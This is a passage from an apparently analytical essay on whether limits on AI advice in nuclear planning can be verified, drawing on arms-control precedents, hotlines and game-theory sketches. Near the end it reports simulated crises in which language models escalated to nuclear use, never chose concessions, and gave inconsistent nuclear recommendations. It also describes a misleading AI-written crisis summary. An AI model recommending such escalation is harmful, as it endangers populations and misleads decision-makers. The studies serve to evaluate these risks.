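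The convention provides for challenge inspections when routine visits can't settle a suspicion. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse, though it can apply managed access. No state had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Only states, not OPCW staff, can start an investigation, as the director-general of the OPCW (2025) reminded members that October.

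*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (2019)*, a law-journal article, argues that the American-led coalition should have demanded a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack. Governments may have avoided requesting these inspections because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser, or because the accused could demand an inspection in return. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons says only that negotiators designed the procedure for a different political environment. Preparations are also incomplete, since 51 member states had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors by May 2025.

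An unused inspection right may still deter cheating, since a government cannot be sure that others will never use it. But copying the right into an agreement limiting AI advice would not achieve much, because the convention lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors land before admitting them to the site. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that long, but the staff in the reef case could have removed a workstation on the first day.

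Syria shows how long a false declaration can last even with inspectors in the country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under international pressure, and within about a year had handed over the weapons it declared. In August 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, officials destroyed 42 more munitions left from its programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

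Purpose becomes much easier to establish once someone uses a weapon. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation accusing Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says that OPCW staff found the investigation's methods met their standards, and calls for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Ukraine could collect evidence because the gas landed on its own soldiers, just as victims of hacking find traces on their own computers. The 1925 Geneva Protocol also relied on the visibility of weapons use. It banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as the most observable part of the problem.

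### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose. It prohibits making or keeping microbes and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

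The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. The decisive evidence came from people, above all Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

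American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991. The next year the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and later to military ones. The visitors saw fermenters and test chambers that they thought made little sense for vaccines, while their hosts said the equipment had peaceful uses. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return, including commercial drug plants, and claimed to find suspicious things there too. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s without Western inspectors ever getting into Russia's military laboratories.

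Meanwhile, a larger group of states was negotiating a protocol to the convention that would have required declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. Supporters thought that some access was better than none, and that Washington was demanding a certainty no treaty could offer. The stated American objection included both of Vaynman and Volpe's problems.

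Inspectors also have little to count in biology because bacteria, unlike plutonium, multiply. One bacterium that divides every half hour has about a billion descendants after 15 hours, so a laboratory can comply with almost any limit on stocks and still grow a dangerous amount in a few days.

In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening it. The group's topics include compliance and verification, as the American government noted in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. As of late 2026 the convention still has no verification system.

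### What could stand in for the purpose of advice?

A ban on models in nuclear planning would define a violation by purpose, much as the chemical and biological conventions do. The same request to the same model would be legal in the supply branch and illegal in the planning cell. Nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with this problem by checking a material, plant or quantity as a proxy for purpose. A good proxy is something a cheat needs and most honest users don't have. Plutonium nearly meets both conditions. Thiodiglycol is a weaker proxy because ink makers have it and a cheat could make a chemical weapon without it, and fermenters are weaker still.

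For AI advice, the two sides could try to monitor dedicated crisis systems, meaning software connected to a ministry's radar, cables and war plans. Such systems take months to build and involve contractors, budgets and special rooms, so a rival has some chance of noticing them. A rule could ban them or require both sides to declare them. But the staff in the reef case had no such system and pasted text into a general model, so the rule would not have changed the summary that omitted the steering failure.

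Records of approved software might be a broader proxy for AI use. Armed forces normally approve a program before anyone may install it on a secret network, and they record which offices may use it. The two sides could agree not to approve any language model for their nuclear planning networks, and let each other inspect the list of approved programs. This would catch large-scale official use, but it would miss an officer who used an unapproved program, and the government under suspicion would keep the list. A routine update might also add a language model to an approved word processor, so a ministry could break the rule unintentionally.

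Trained staff are harder to hide than software because courses, manuals and exercises leave traces. But officers could practise legally on ordinary staff work, so the training would also be common in ministries that kept to the limits, and a rival that treated it as evidence of cheating would raise many false alarms.

All three would work best against a government that wanted to use models openly and well, with good data, proper approval and practised staff. They would still have some value against a cheat, by pushing it towards clumsier methods. But the IAEA can concentrate on kilograms of plutonium because a few grams won't make a bomb, whereas in the reef case one summary on one night was enough to mislead the leader. Negotiators would therefore have no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" to write into an agreement.

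### Would a purpose-built adviser be easier to recognise?

The stand-ins would become more useful if military advisers were clearly different from ordinary ones. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, considers how that might happen. The paper applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular jobs. "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, and the dilemma is that states will want such models throughout their economies, but the same models will strengthen their armed forces.

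Hickey looks for differences between civilian and military use at each stage of development. A model's algorithms and the general text used in early training reveal almost nothing. The smaller set of data used to adapt the model later can reveal more. For example, satellite images of missile launchers suggest a military customer. But adaptation takes few resources, so a civilian model can quickly become a military one. Hickey rates the ease of telling military from civilian use as low to medium for computing power, medium for software, and high for military hardware, because a missile can do only a few things whatever model guides it.

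Narrow abilities can also reassure a rival. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defence system, which could stop medium-range missiles like Iran's but was of little use against Russia's. A general model can't offer that reassurance, because a model that plans deliveries may also be able to plan an attack. Hickey therefore proposes, among other things, steering military models towards specialised functions so that they differ from the models used in the economy. This already holds for drones, which need fast, compact navigation software. Hickey leaves open whether it will hold for military planning, where size and speed matter less.

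Developments since then suggest that it won't. Defense Llama, GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's classified use of Claude all relied on general models. In 2024 Hickey wrote that armed forces had barely begun to integrate such models. They have since done so largely by buying the same models as everyone else. The software around the model is specialised. Examples include Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, which Hickey says were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. These products connect a model to military data, and an inspector could probably recognise them.

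Recognising them would help only if a general model were a poor substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors catch 90 per cent of violations that involve a purpose-built adviser but only 3 per cent of those on a hidden computer with a general model. Let the purpose-built adviser be worth 1 to a government that gets away with using it, and let exposure cost 4. Using the purpose-built adviser is then a terrible bet. With the general model, the government loses 4 with a probability of 3 per cent and keeps its gain, g, with a probability of 97 per cent, so cheating pays when

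0.97g > 0.03 × 4, or g > 0.12.

Monitoring the purpose-built systems would therefore deter this government only if a general model gave it less than about an eighth of their value. That might be true for tasks that depend on live radar data, but a general model is probably worth much more than an eighth for summarising 600 items and suggesting four responses.

Specialisation also helps to distinguish civilian from military use, which is what Hickey, like Vaynman and Volpe, wants to do. A reciprocal limit on advice would usually have to separate two kinds of work inside the same defence ministry, such as ordering fuel and advising on a nuclear strike. An inspector might be certain that a system was military and still not know whether anyone had used it for the forbidden purpose.

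### Where AI advice belongs

AI advice scores low on each of Vaynman and Volpe's tests of distinguishability. The forbidden and permitted versions can be the same file on the same machine. Their development overlaps almost completely, officers use both at ordinary desks, and switching between them takes seconds. Integration is high because the same models draft letters, write software and sort intelligence across the armed forces and the economy, and another copy costs almost nothing. Low distinguishability and high integration together put AI advice in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect most military AI to fall. They suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities, although states could then respond to a violation only after it had caused damage.

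A limit on AI advice might be easier to verify if it covered only nuclear planning. The chemical industry is huge, but only specialised units handled chemical weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is why inspection was possible. Nuclear planning is also a small activity, often done on separate networks and in guarded rooms, so inspectors could stay away from the rest of the ministry and would learn little about conventional forces. Permitted and prohibited uses of AI advice would still be hard to tell apart, but the advice covered would be narrow in its use. Nuclear technology has the same two features, and states accept intrusive inspections of it.

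West Germany could open its reactors to inspectors because they contained no war plans. The comparison fails for a nuclear planning room, where inspectors would see mostly war plans, and an enemy who learned the targets and procedures might be able to disrupt a strike. Inspecting a smaller area would put fewer secrets at risk, but the most damaging ones would still be among them. A limit that applied only to that area would also miss an AI-written summary carried in on paper from elsewhere in the ministry. The case for inspection is stronger if the two sides set up a room or server for it that holds no real plans, but inspectors would then be checking only that room or server.

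States can still reach some kinds of agreement on technologies in the dead zone. Of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe put there, only modern biotechnology has a treaty, and its members signed without any system for checking one another's compliance.

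## What can pledges, declarations and exchanges do without verification?

Nuclear powers have also made unverifiable promises about software, and these are the closest precedent for an unverified limit on AI advice. In the 1990s the United States agreed with Russia, and later with China, that they would stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Keeping the promise meant changing settings on computers in guarded silos and submarines, and crews could change them back within minutes.

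### Missiles without targets

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the first pledge in Moscow in January 1994. From 30 May, neither country's strategic missiles would have targets, and the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994).

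Three of the four American missile types then carried no targeting information, according to *Mutual Detargeting*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans set the fourth, the older Minuteman III, to an area of open ocean because its computer needed a constant reference to stay aligned. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, wrote in *Nukes Without Targets*, published in The Moscow Times, that Russia would remove the flight programs from all its missiles.

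Kozin acknowledged that crews would stay on duty around the clock and could reload their computers in minutes after a coded order. The American summary gives a range of seconds to minutes. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, told an American television reporter in 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes" (quoted in Waller, 1997, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*).

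Russia may have had to change almost nothing to keep the promise. In *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, the defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer pointed out that Soviet planners had prepared for wars against four nuclear powers in many combinations. He therefore thought that Russian missiles already received their targets together with the launch order.

Neither side allowed outside inspection. Kozin suggested fitting each missile's computer with a tag that was impossible to fake and that the other side could read by satellite, an early idea similar to attestation. He conceded that it would hardly work on a submerged submarine. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, said the Pentagon had told Congress that nobody could verify the pledge. His speech appears in the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), a record of the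 debate.

Weldon objected to how Clinton had used the pledge. By his count, Clinton had told audiences 130 times by June 1997 that Russian missiles no longer threatened or pointed at the United States. Weldon feared that voters who believed this would see less need for defence spending. He supported an amendment that asked Clinton to certify in writing whether the United States could tell where a Russian missile was aimed. Ron Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against the amendment, agreed with its substance but objected that it asked the president to certify things nobody could know.

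A leader could misuse a pledge on AI advice in the same way, by announcing that the other side's nuclear planners no longer used advice from chatbots. The announcement would do harm if officials believed it and checked the reasons for the rival's moves less carefully.

Supporters also argued that detargeting would help in an accidental launch. Clinton said in 1998 that the later pledge with China "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond, in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. He was wrong, because removing a missile's target does not prevent its launch and at best changes where it lands. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer then at the Brookings Institution, disputed even this benefit for Russian missiles, saying they would automatically return to their old targets after an accidental launch, as the Arms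 Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports.

Even so, an unverified promise can reduce the harm from accidents. A government planning an attack will retarget its missiles first, but a missile launched by accident would follow its default setting, so a safe default can help without any inspector. Much forbidden use of AI advice would probably also be careless rather than deliberate. The duty officer in the reef case, for example, wanted a summary by seven o'clock and was not trying to deceive a foreign power. If a pledge led the ministry to block the chatbot on staff machines and order staff to read the original reports, some of that use would stop, even though the rival could not confirm it.

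China was harder to persuade. Washington sought a detargeting pledge before President Jiang Zemin's visit in October 1997, but Beijing insisted that the two countries also promise not to use nuclear weapons first, as Erlanger (1998) reported in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*. American doctrine rejected such promises as meaningless and unverifiable. Detargeting was just as unverifiable, and Erlanger called it "essentially symbolic". Washington probably treated the two differently because a no-first-use promise would have worried Asian allies that relied on American nuclear protection, whereas detargeting would barely slow a nuclear exchange.

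China eventually dropped its condition, and Clinton and Jiang announced the pledge in Beijing in June 1998. Jiang said it showed the world that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. The pledge may have been worth making as a message about relations, but it gave neither side reliable information about the other's missiles.

Some experts wanted countries to go further and store warheads apart from missiles, which would have slowed a launch. In May 1997 Yeltsin appeared to offer something like this when he announced that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO members. His aides quickly explained that he had meant detargeting.

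### Two crews, one set of screens

In 1979 someone at the American warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews prepared to retaliate. Leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from warning satellites, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000).

Twenty years later, both countries worried about a different software fault. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might confuse 2000 with 1900. If warning systems failed at midnight, officers might see a false warning of an attack, or see nothing and fear that one was under way. Blair told The Washington Times (1999) that the fault made a false signal more likely to cause a launch, though he expected the systems to "fail safe and not fail deadly". The Pentagon insisted there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation.

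In September 1999, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, and Sergeyev, by then Russia's defence minister, agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. Kozaryn (1999) reports in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that the United States promised to give Russian observers missile warnings and other immediate information about destabilising events, such as airspace violations.

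The centre was at an air force base in Colorado. It had a secure telephone line to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported while the centre was operating. They received data from the North American warning command in Cheyenne Mountain. If they saw signs of a launch anywhere, they were to consult each other and telephone Moscow.

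According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*, nineteen Russian officers served at the centre over the New Year, even though Moscow and Washington were quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya. The date change caused no nuclear crisis, so the centre was never tested in one.

The centre was easy to accept because both governments feared the same fault on the same night, neither had to give up a weapon, and the visitors were due to leave within weeks. The Americans also controlled what appeared on the screens. A Russian officer could learn that a missile had taken off, but not how American staff would interpret the launch or what they would advise the president to do.

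Making the arrangement permanent was harder. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to open a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where each would give the other nearly immediate, continuous information from warning sensors, according to an American government report listed in FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* (2000). The centre never opened. The two sides could not settle practical matters such as taxes and legal liability, and this time they had no fixed deadline to push them to agree.

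Two rivals worried about AI errors could station officers in each other's crisis centres in the same way. The visitors would learn little about how the host used models, because the host could keep its analysts in another room, but they could correct the model's mistakes. In the reef case, the chief of staff could have asked a visiting officer at five in the morning whether the other ship had lost its steering. The answer would have supplied the fact missing from the summary, if the officer could get it quickly and the chief of staff believed it.

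### From the hotline to the AI incident channel

A hotline can do the same job without a foreign officer in the building. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning reached Moscow, but a hotline can't make the other side act on a message.

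The United States and China opened a direct line between their presidents in May 1998, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Each also agreed to send observers to one of the other's training exercises. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

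At that meeting they also agreed on what the Chinese foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the terms similarly. The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

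It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but that the two governments had not announced what these would be or when they would negotiate them. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working.

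The channel also lacks basic terms. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had not defined an incident either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to tell each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as a hospital shutting down after an accidental cyberattack.

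Neither definition clearly covers bad advice. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, as CNN's sources described it, involved no break-in and caused no damage. A definition covering any AI error that moved military forces would include it. Even then, the Americans could have reported the error only after finding it, and they would have had to admit to Beijing how close they had come to seizing the ship.

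That embarrassment would make such an admission believable. The rival would learn that the sender's staff used a model, for what task, and how it failed, which is more than most spying would reveal. But the absence of a message would not mean that no model had been used, because advice that seemed to work would never count as an incident. A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an AI accident. The recipient would then have to judge the excuse with no more evidence than it had before.

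### What War on the Rocks claims for such measures

War on the Rocks suggests judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notifications and visits, that rivals take to reduce misjudgement without proving compliance. The dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's AI development or change which country was ahead. War on the Rocks argues for them on the grounds that both governments would prefer not to stumble into a war because of an AI error, and that Washington and Moscow agreed on similar steps while they were enemies. Such measures can also establish what normal behaviour looks like, so that a departure from it serves as an early warning.

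The essay acknowledges that governments can easily abandon these measures, that the measures are unlikely to deter aggression, and that talks about them can become an end in themselves. For example, European and North American states exchange information about their armed forces under the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop supplying its data.

The example also weakens the claim about early warning, since Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year before it stopped taking part in the exchange. A sudden end to an exchange may still be informative in other cases. If two ministries had swapped monthly reports on their AI use for five years and one stopped sending them during a crisis, the other would have reason to worry. But it could not tell whether its rival had broken the limit or had just become more secretive, as governments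 do in a crisis.

### Doctrine and lists of uses

Governments could also publish rules for their own staff. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States made much the same promise of human involvement as the one in the working paper submitted at the United Nations that year. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in decisions on nuclear use was "currently impractical". Su, Wan and colleagues quote both statements in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A rival could not learn from either statement whether a planner may ask a chatbot for options.

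Identical wording might not commit two governments to the same limits, because they can define the same term differently. Su and colleagues explain that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The American definition also includes planning and decision-making. If both governments promised to keep AI out of "nuclear command and control", the American promise would cover staff advice, but the Chinese one might not.

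One study proposes that nuclear-armed states issue national declarations of how they intend to integrate AI, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council. States could add hotlines for incidents involving AI, which, according to the study, would be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. It also suggests that states work out together which features of AI systems each side finds destabilising, and that they ban autonomous nuclear weapons.

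Since states are unlikely to give up useful technology, Su and colleagues also propose borrowing from Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 that set rules for dangerous encounters between armed forces. Those rules governed what ships, aircraft and troops did, which the other side could often see. Of the SIPRI proposals, the declarations come closest to covering advisory use, but their value would depend on detail. A declaration that models may translate intercepts but not rank military options would give the rival something to compare with later evidence, whereas a declaration that AI "supports" staff would be true of almost any ministry.

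An inventory of AI uses would be more specific still. Under rules dating from a 2020 executive order, American civilian agencies publish lists of the tasks they use AI for. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do most of the work that a limit on AI advice would cover. China does not appear to publish a comparable list.

Two governments could exchange secret inventories instead. An entry such as "summarising incident reports, operations directorate" would directly confirm advisory use. A missing entry would be much weaker evidence that a use doesn't exist, because officials would list only the uses they knew about and chose to include. The duty officer's improvised summary, for example, would probably not appear.

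### When is a declaration worth believing?

A declaration tells a rival something only if a government that was breaking the limit would be less willing to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that a government secretly uses models in nuclear planning. If every government would deny it, guilty or not, a denial leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. If every innocent government would issue the denial but only a quarter of guilty ones would dare to, the estimate falls to

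(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6 per cent.

That is a larger change than four clean inspections produced in the earlier hidden workstation example. But it is hard to find a declaration that three-quarters of cheats would refuse to make.

A lie is riskier when more people know it is one. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of revealing it to the rival, through a newspaper, a spy or a careless remark. If n people know and act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is

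1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With five people, the chance of exposure is 0.5 per cent. With about 220, it reaches 20 per cent, which is enough to deter a government that has four times as much to lose as to gain. With 2,000, it is 86 per cent. Only a handful of people need to know about a hidden model in one planning office, so a leader could deny it fairly safely. But if the ministry had trained 2,000 officers to write their own options first, and then told them to ignore the rule, all of them would know it was being broken.

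Auditors can raise the risk of exposure with fewer people, because finding and reporting false statements is their job. An inspector general who compared the secret inventory with the ministry's software licences might notice an omission that no planner would mention. The auditor would then need a way to report it to someone outside the ministry, such as a legislative committee. To deter cheating, exposure would also have to harm the government. A leak would embarrass a government that had boasted publicly about its restraint more than one that had made a vague private promise.

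By this test, the measures rank roughly as follows, from most to least informative about advisory use.

| Measure | What would make deception costly | What a rival would learn about advisory use |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed doctrine that thousands of officers train to | Many people would know that practice contradicted it | How staff normally use models, though not what a small cell does |
| An inventory that domestic auditors check | An auditor might find and report an omission | Which offices officially use models, and for which tasks |
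| Joint exercises | Staff would have to perform convincingly in front of the rival | Whether they can work as the rule requires |
| Notification of incidents | An admission embarrasses the sender, but silence costs nothing | A few failures that the sender chooses to report |
| Officers in each other's centres | The host would have to keep up appearances every day, but it controls what visitors see | Very little about models, though visitors could correct false reports |
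| A leader's pledge | Almost nothing, unless it leads to orders that staff must follow | What the leader wants the rival to believe |

The detargeting pledges rank near the bottom. Missile crews and technicians would have known if their own side had ignored the order, which made the promise somewhat more credible. But a government that kept it gave up almost nothing, and if Felgenhauer was right, a Russian crew might not have noticed any difference.

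The order would change if the purpose were to prevent a war rather than to learn about software. In the reef case, a visiting officer or a hotline could have supplied the missing fact within minutes. Even a well-written doctrine, by contrast, would have helped only if the duty officer had followed it.

The ranking also depends on the country. If officials in Beijing were ten times less likely than those in Washington to reveal a lie, 2,000 witnesses would give only an 18 per cent chance of exposure, just too low to deter lying in the example above. Beijing could make up part of the difference by publishing more detailed staff rules than Washington does, or by inviting observers to exercises more often. Otherwise an American declaration would be stronger evidence than an identical Chinese one.

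## Should a state accept a limit that it cannot check?

An American official could see that imbalance as a reason to reject any limit. AI advisers help a state decide faster and consider more of the facts. A rival that promises to give them up can keep using them in a locked office, and the other side will probably never find out. Because an open state will mostly keep its promise and a closed state can safely break it, the limit would bind only the open state, which would lose a useful tool and give its rival an advantage.

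Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that satellites cannot see into the buildings where people develop AI, and that a determined government could disguise what its software does. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should not rely on one to protect their nuclear forces.

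Lin's main concern in that passage is AI that could help a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces, for example by finding submarines. A state that secretly kept such a tool might gain a decisive advantage, but it is less obvious that secretly keeping a chatbot in a planning office would give it one. Lin also does not claim that open states are more honest, and he favours restraint when a state's use of AI puts that state itself at risk.

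The Biological Weapons Convention provides some evidence for the claim about honesty, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. But President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that the weapons were militarily useful. The United States did not restart the programme when it learned how much Moscow had cheated. Keeping to the ban put the United States at little disadvantage because it had little use for the weapons. The objection to a limit on AI advice therefore depends on how useful the advice is.

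### When is cheating worthwhile?

Suppose each of two rival governments either uses AI advisers or abstains. A user gains *a* from better staff work and loses *h* from errors it would not otherwise have made. Its use also raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. Each side loses *s* from that added risk, or 2*s* if both use advisers. A user also gains an edge *r* over a rival that abstains, and the rival loses *r*. These edges cancel out if both use advisers, and each side gets zero if both abstain.

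Whatever the rival does, a government that switches from abstaining to using advisers changes its own result by *a* + *r* − *h* − *s*. It therefore gains by using them when

*a* + *r* > *h* + *s*.

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual use when

*a* < *h* + 2*s*.

The table shows one government's results with the invented values *a* = 4, *h* = 2 and *s* = 3.

| This government | Its rival | Result with no edge (*r* = 0) | Result with an edge of 2 (*r* = 2) |
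|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Uses advisers | Abstains | −1 | 1 |
| Abstains | Uses advisers | −3 | −5 |
| Uses advisers | Uses advisers | −4 | −4 |

If using AI advisers gives a government no edge, abstaining is its best choice whatever its rival does. Even if the rival cheats, the government does better to abstain (−3) than to start using advisers itself (−4), so it does not need to verify the limit before keeping it.

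With an edge of 2, each government is tempted to cheat, because using advisers against an honest rival gives it 1 instead of 0. If both cheat, both get −4. Verification matters because a government that discovers cheating should resume its own use of advisers. A government that cheats gets 1 if its rival doesn't notice and −4 if its rival notices at once and resumes, so a detection rate above 20 per cent would deter it, as in the first example of deterrence.

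Even then, an unverified limit may be better than none. Suppose a government intends to keep its word and thinks its rival will do so with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is −5(1 − *q*) under the limit and −4 without one, when both sides use advisers. The limit is therefore better if *q* is above 20 per cent. Cheating would leave the honest side worse off than no agreement, as the objection states, but only by 1, whereas both sides gain 4 if the rival complies. The objection is stronger when the edge is bigger. If *r* were 6, the honest side would need to think its rival at least 56 per cent likely to comply.

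If advisers are valuable enough, neither side should want a limit. With *a* at 9 and the other values unchanged, each side gets 1 when both use advisers, which is more than the zero each gets from mutual restraint. Verification matters only when both sides prefer mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat.

The model assumes that both governments have the same values and know them, although one may fear war more or trust its software more. It treats every use of an AI system as equally valuable and equally dangerous. It also treats each government as a single person, although officials have their own concerns, such as the seven o'clock deadline that the duty officer was thinking about in the reef case. It leaves out other countries and what the two sides learn over time.

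The answer also depends on the assumption that one side's edge is the other's loss. If the edge helped the user without hurting the abstainer, a government whose rival cheated would get −3 by abstaining and −4 by cheating too, so it should still keep the limit.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

The values of *h* and *s* depend partly on what models recommend in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five were prone to sudden escalation. Another 2024 study compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' answers could be more aggressive than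 the experts'.

The most alarming recent results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none chose any of them in 329 turns.

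In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at nuclear posturing, but with one it went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Escalation also depended on which models played each other. In the same alliance crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going further than nuclear signalling. If both governments use advisers, the shared risk may therefore be more or less than the 2*s* in the model.

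Payne's game probably exaggerates the danger. Its rules gave territory to the side that took the more escalatory action, so a model that never backed down was partly playing to win. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened only because a random accident in the game raised a lesser attack to the highest level. The models also played leaders, not advisers whose proposals a person could reject.

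Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to the planner's request in the reef case. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country had to decide, and asked eight models to recommend an action. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

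The inconsistency of the answers may be a bigger problem for a ministry. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A planner who asked once would not know that the next answer might be very different. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

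The recommendations also depended on the country. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations included a nuclear option when North Korea was deciding, compared with 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the models had to pick from a fixed list that did not include asking for more information. The study therefore cannot show whether officers would have been more cautious or more consistent.

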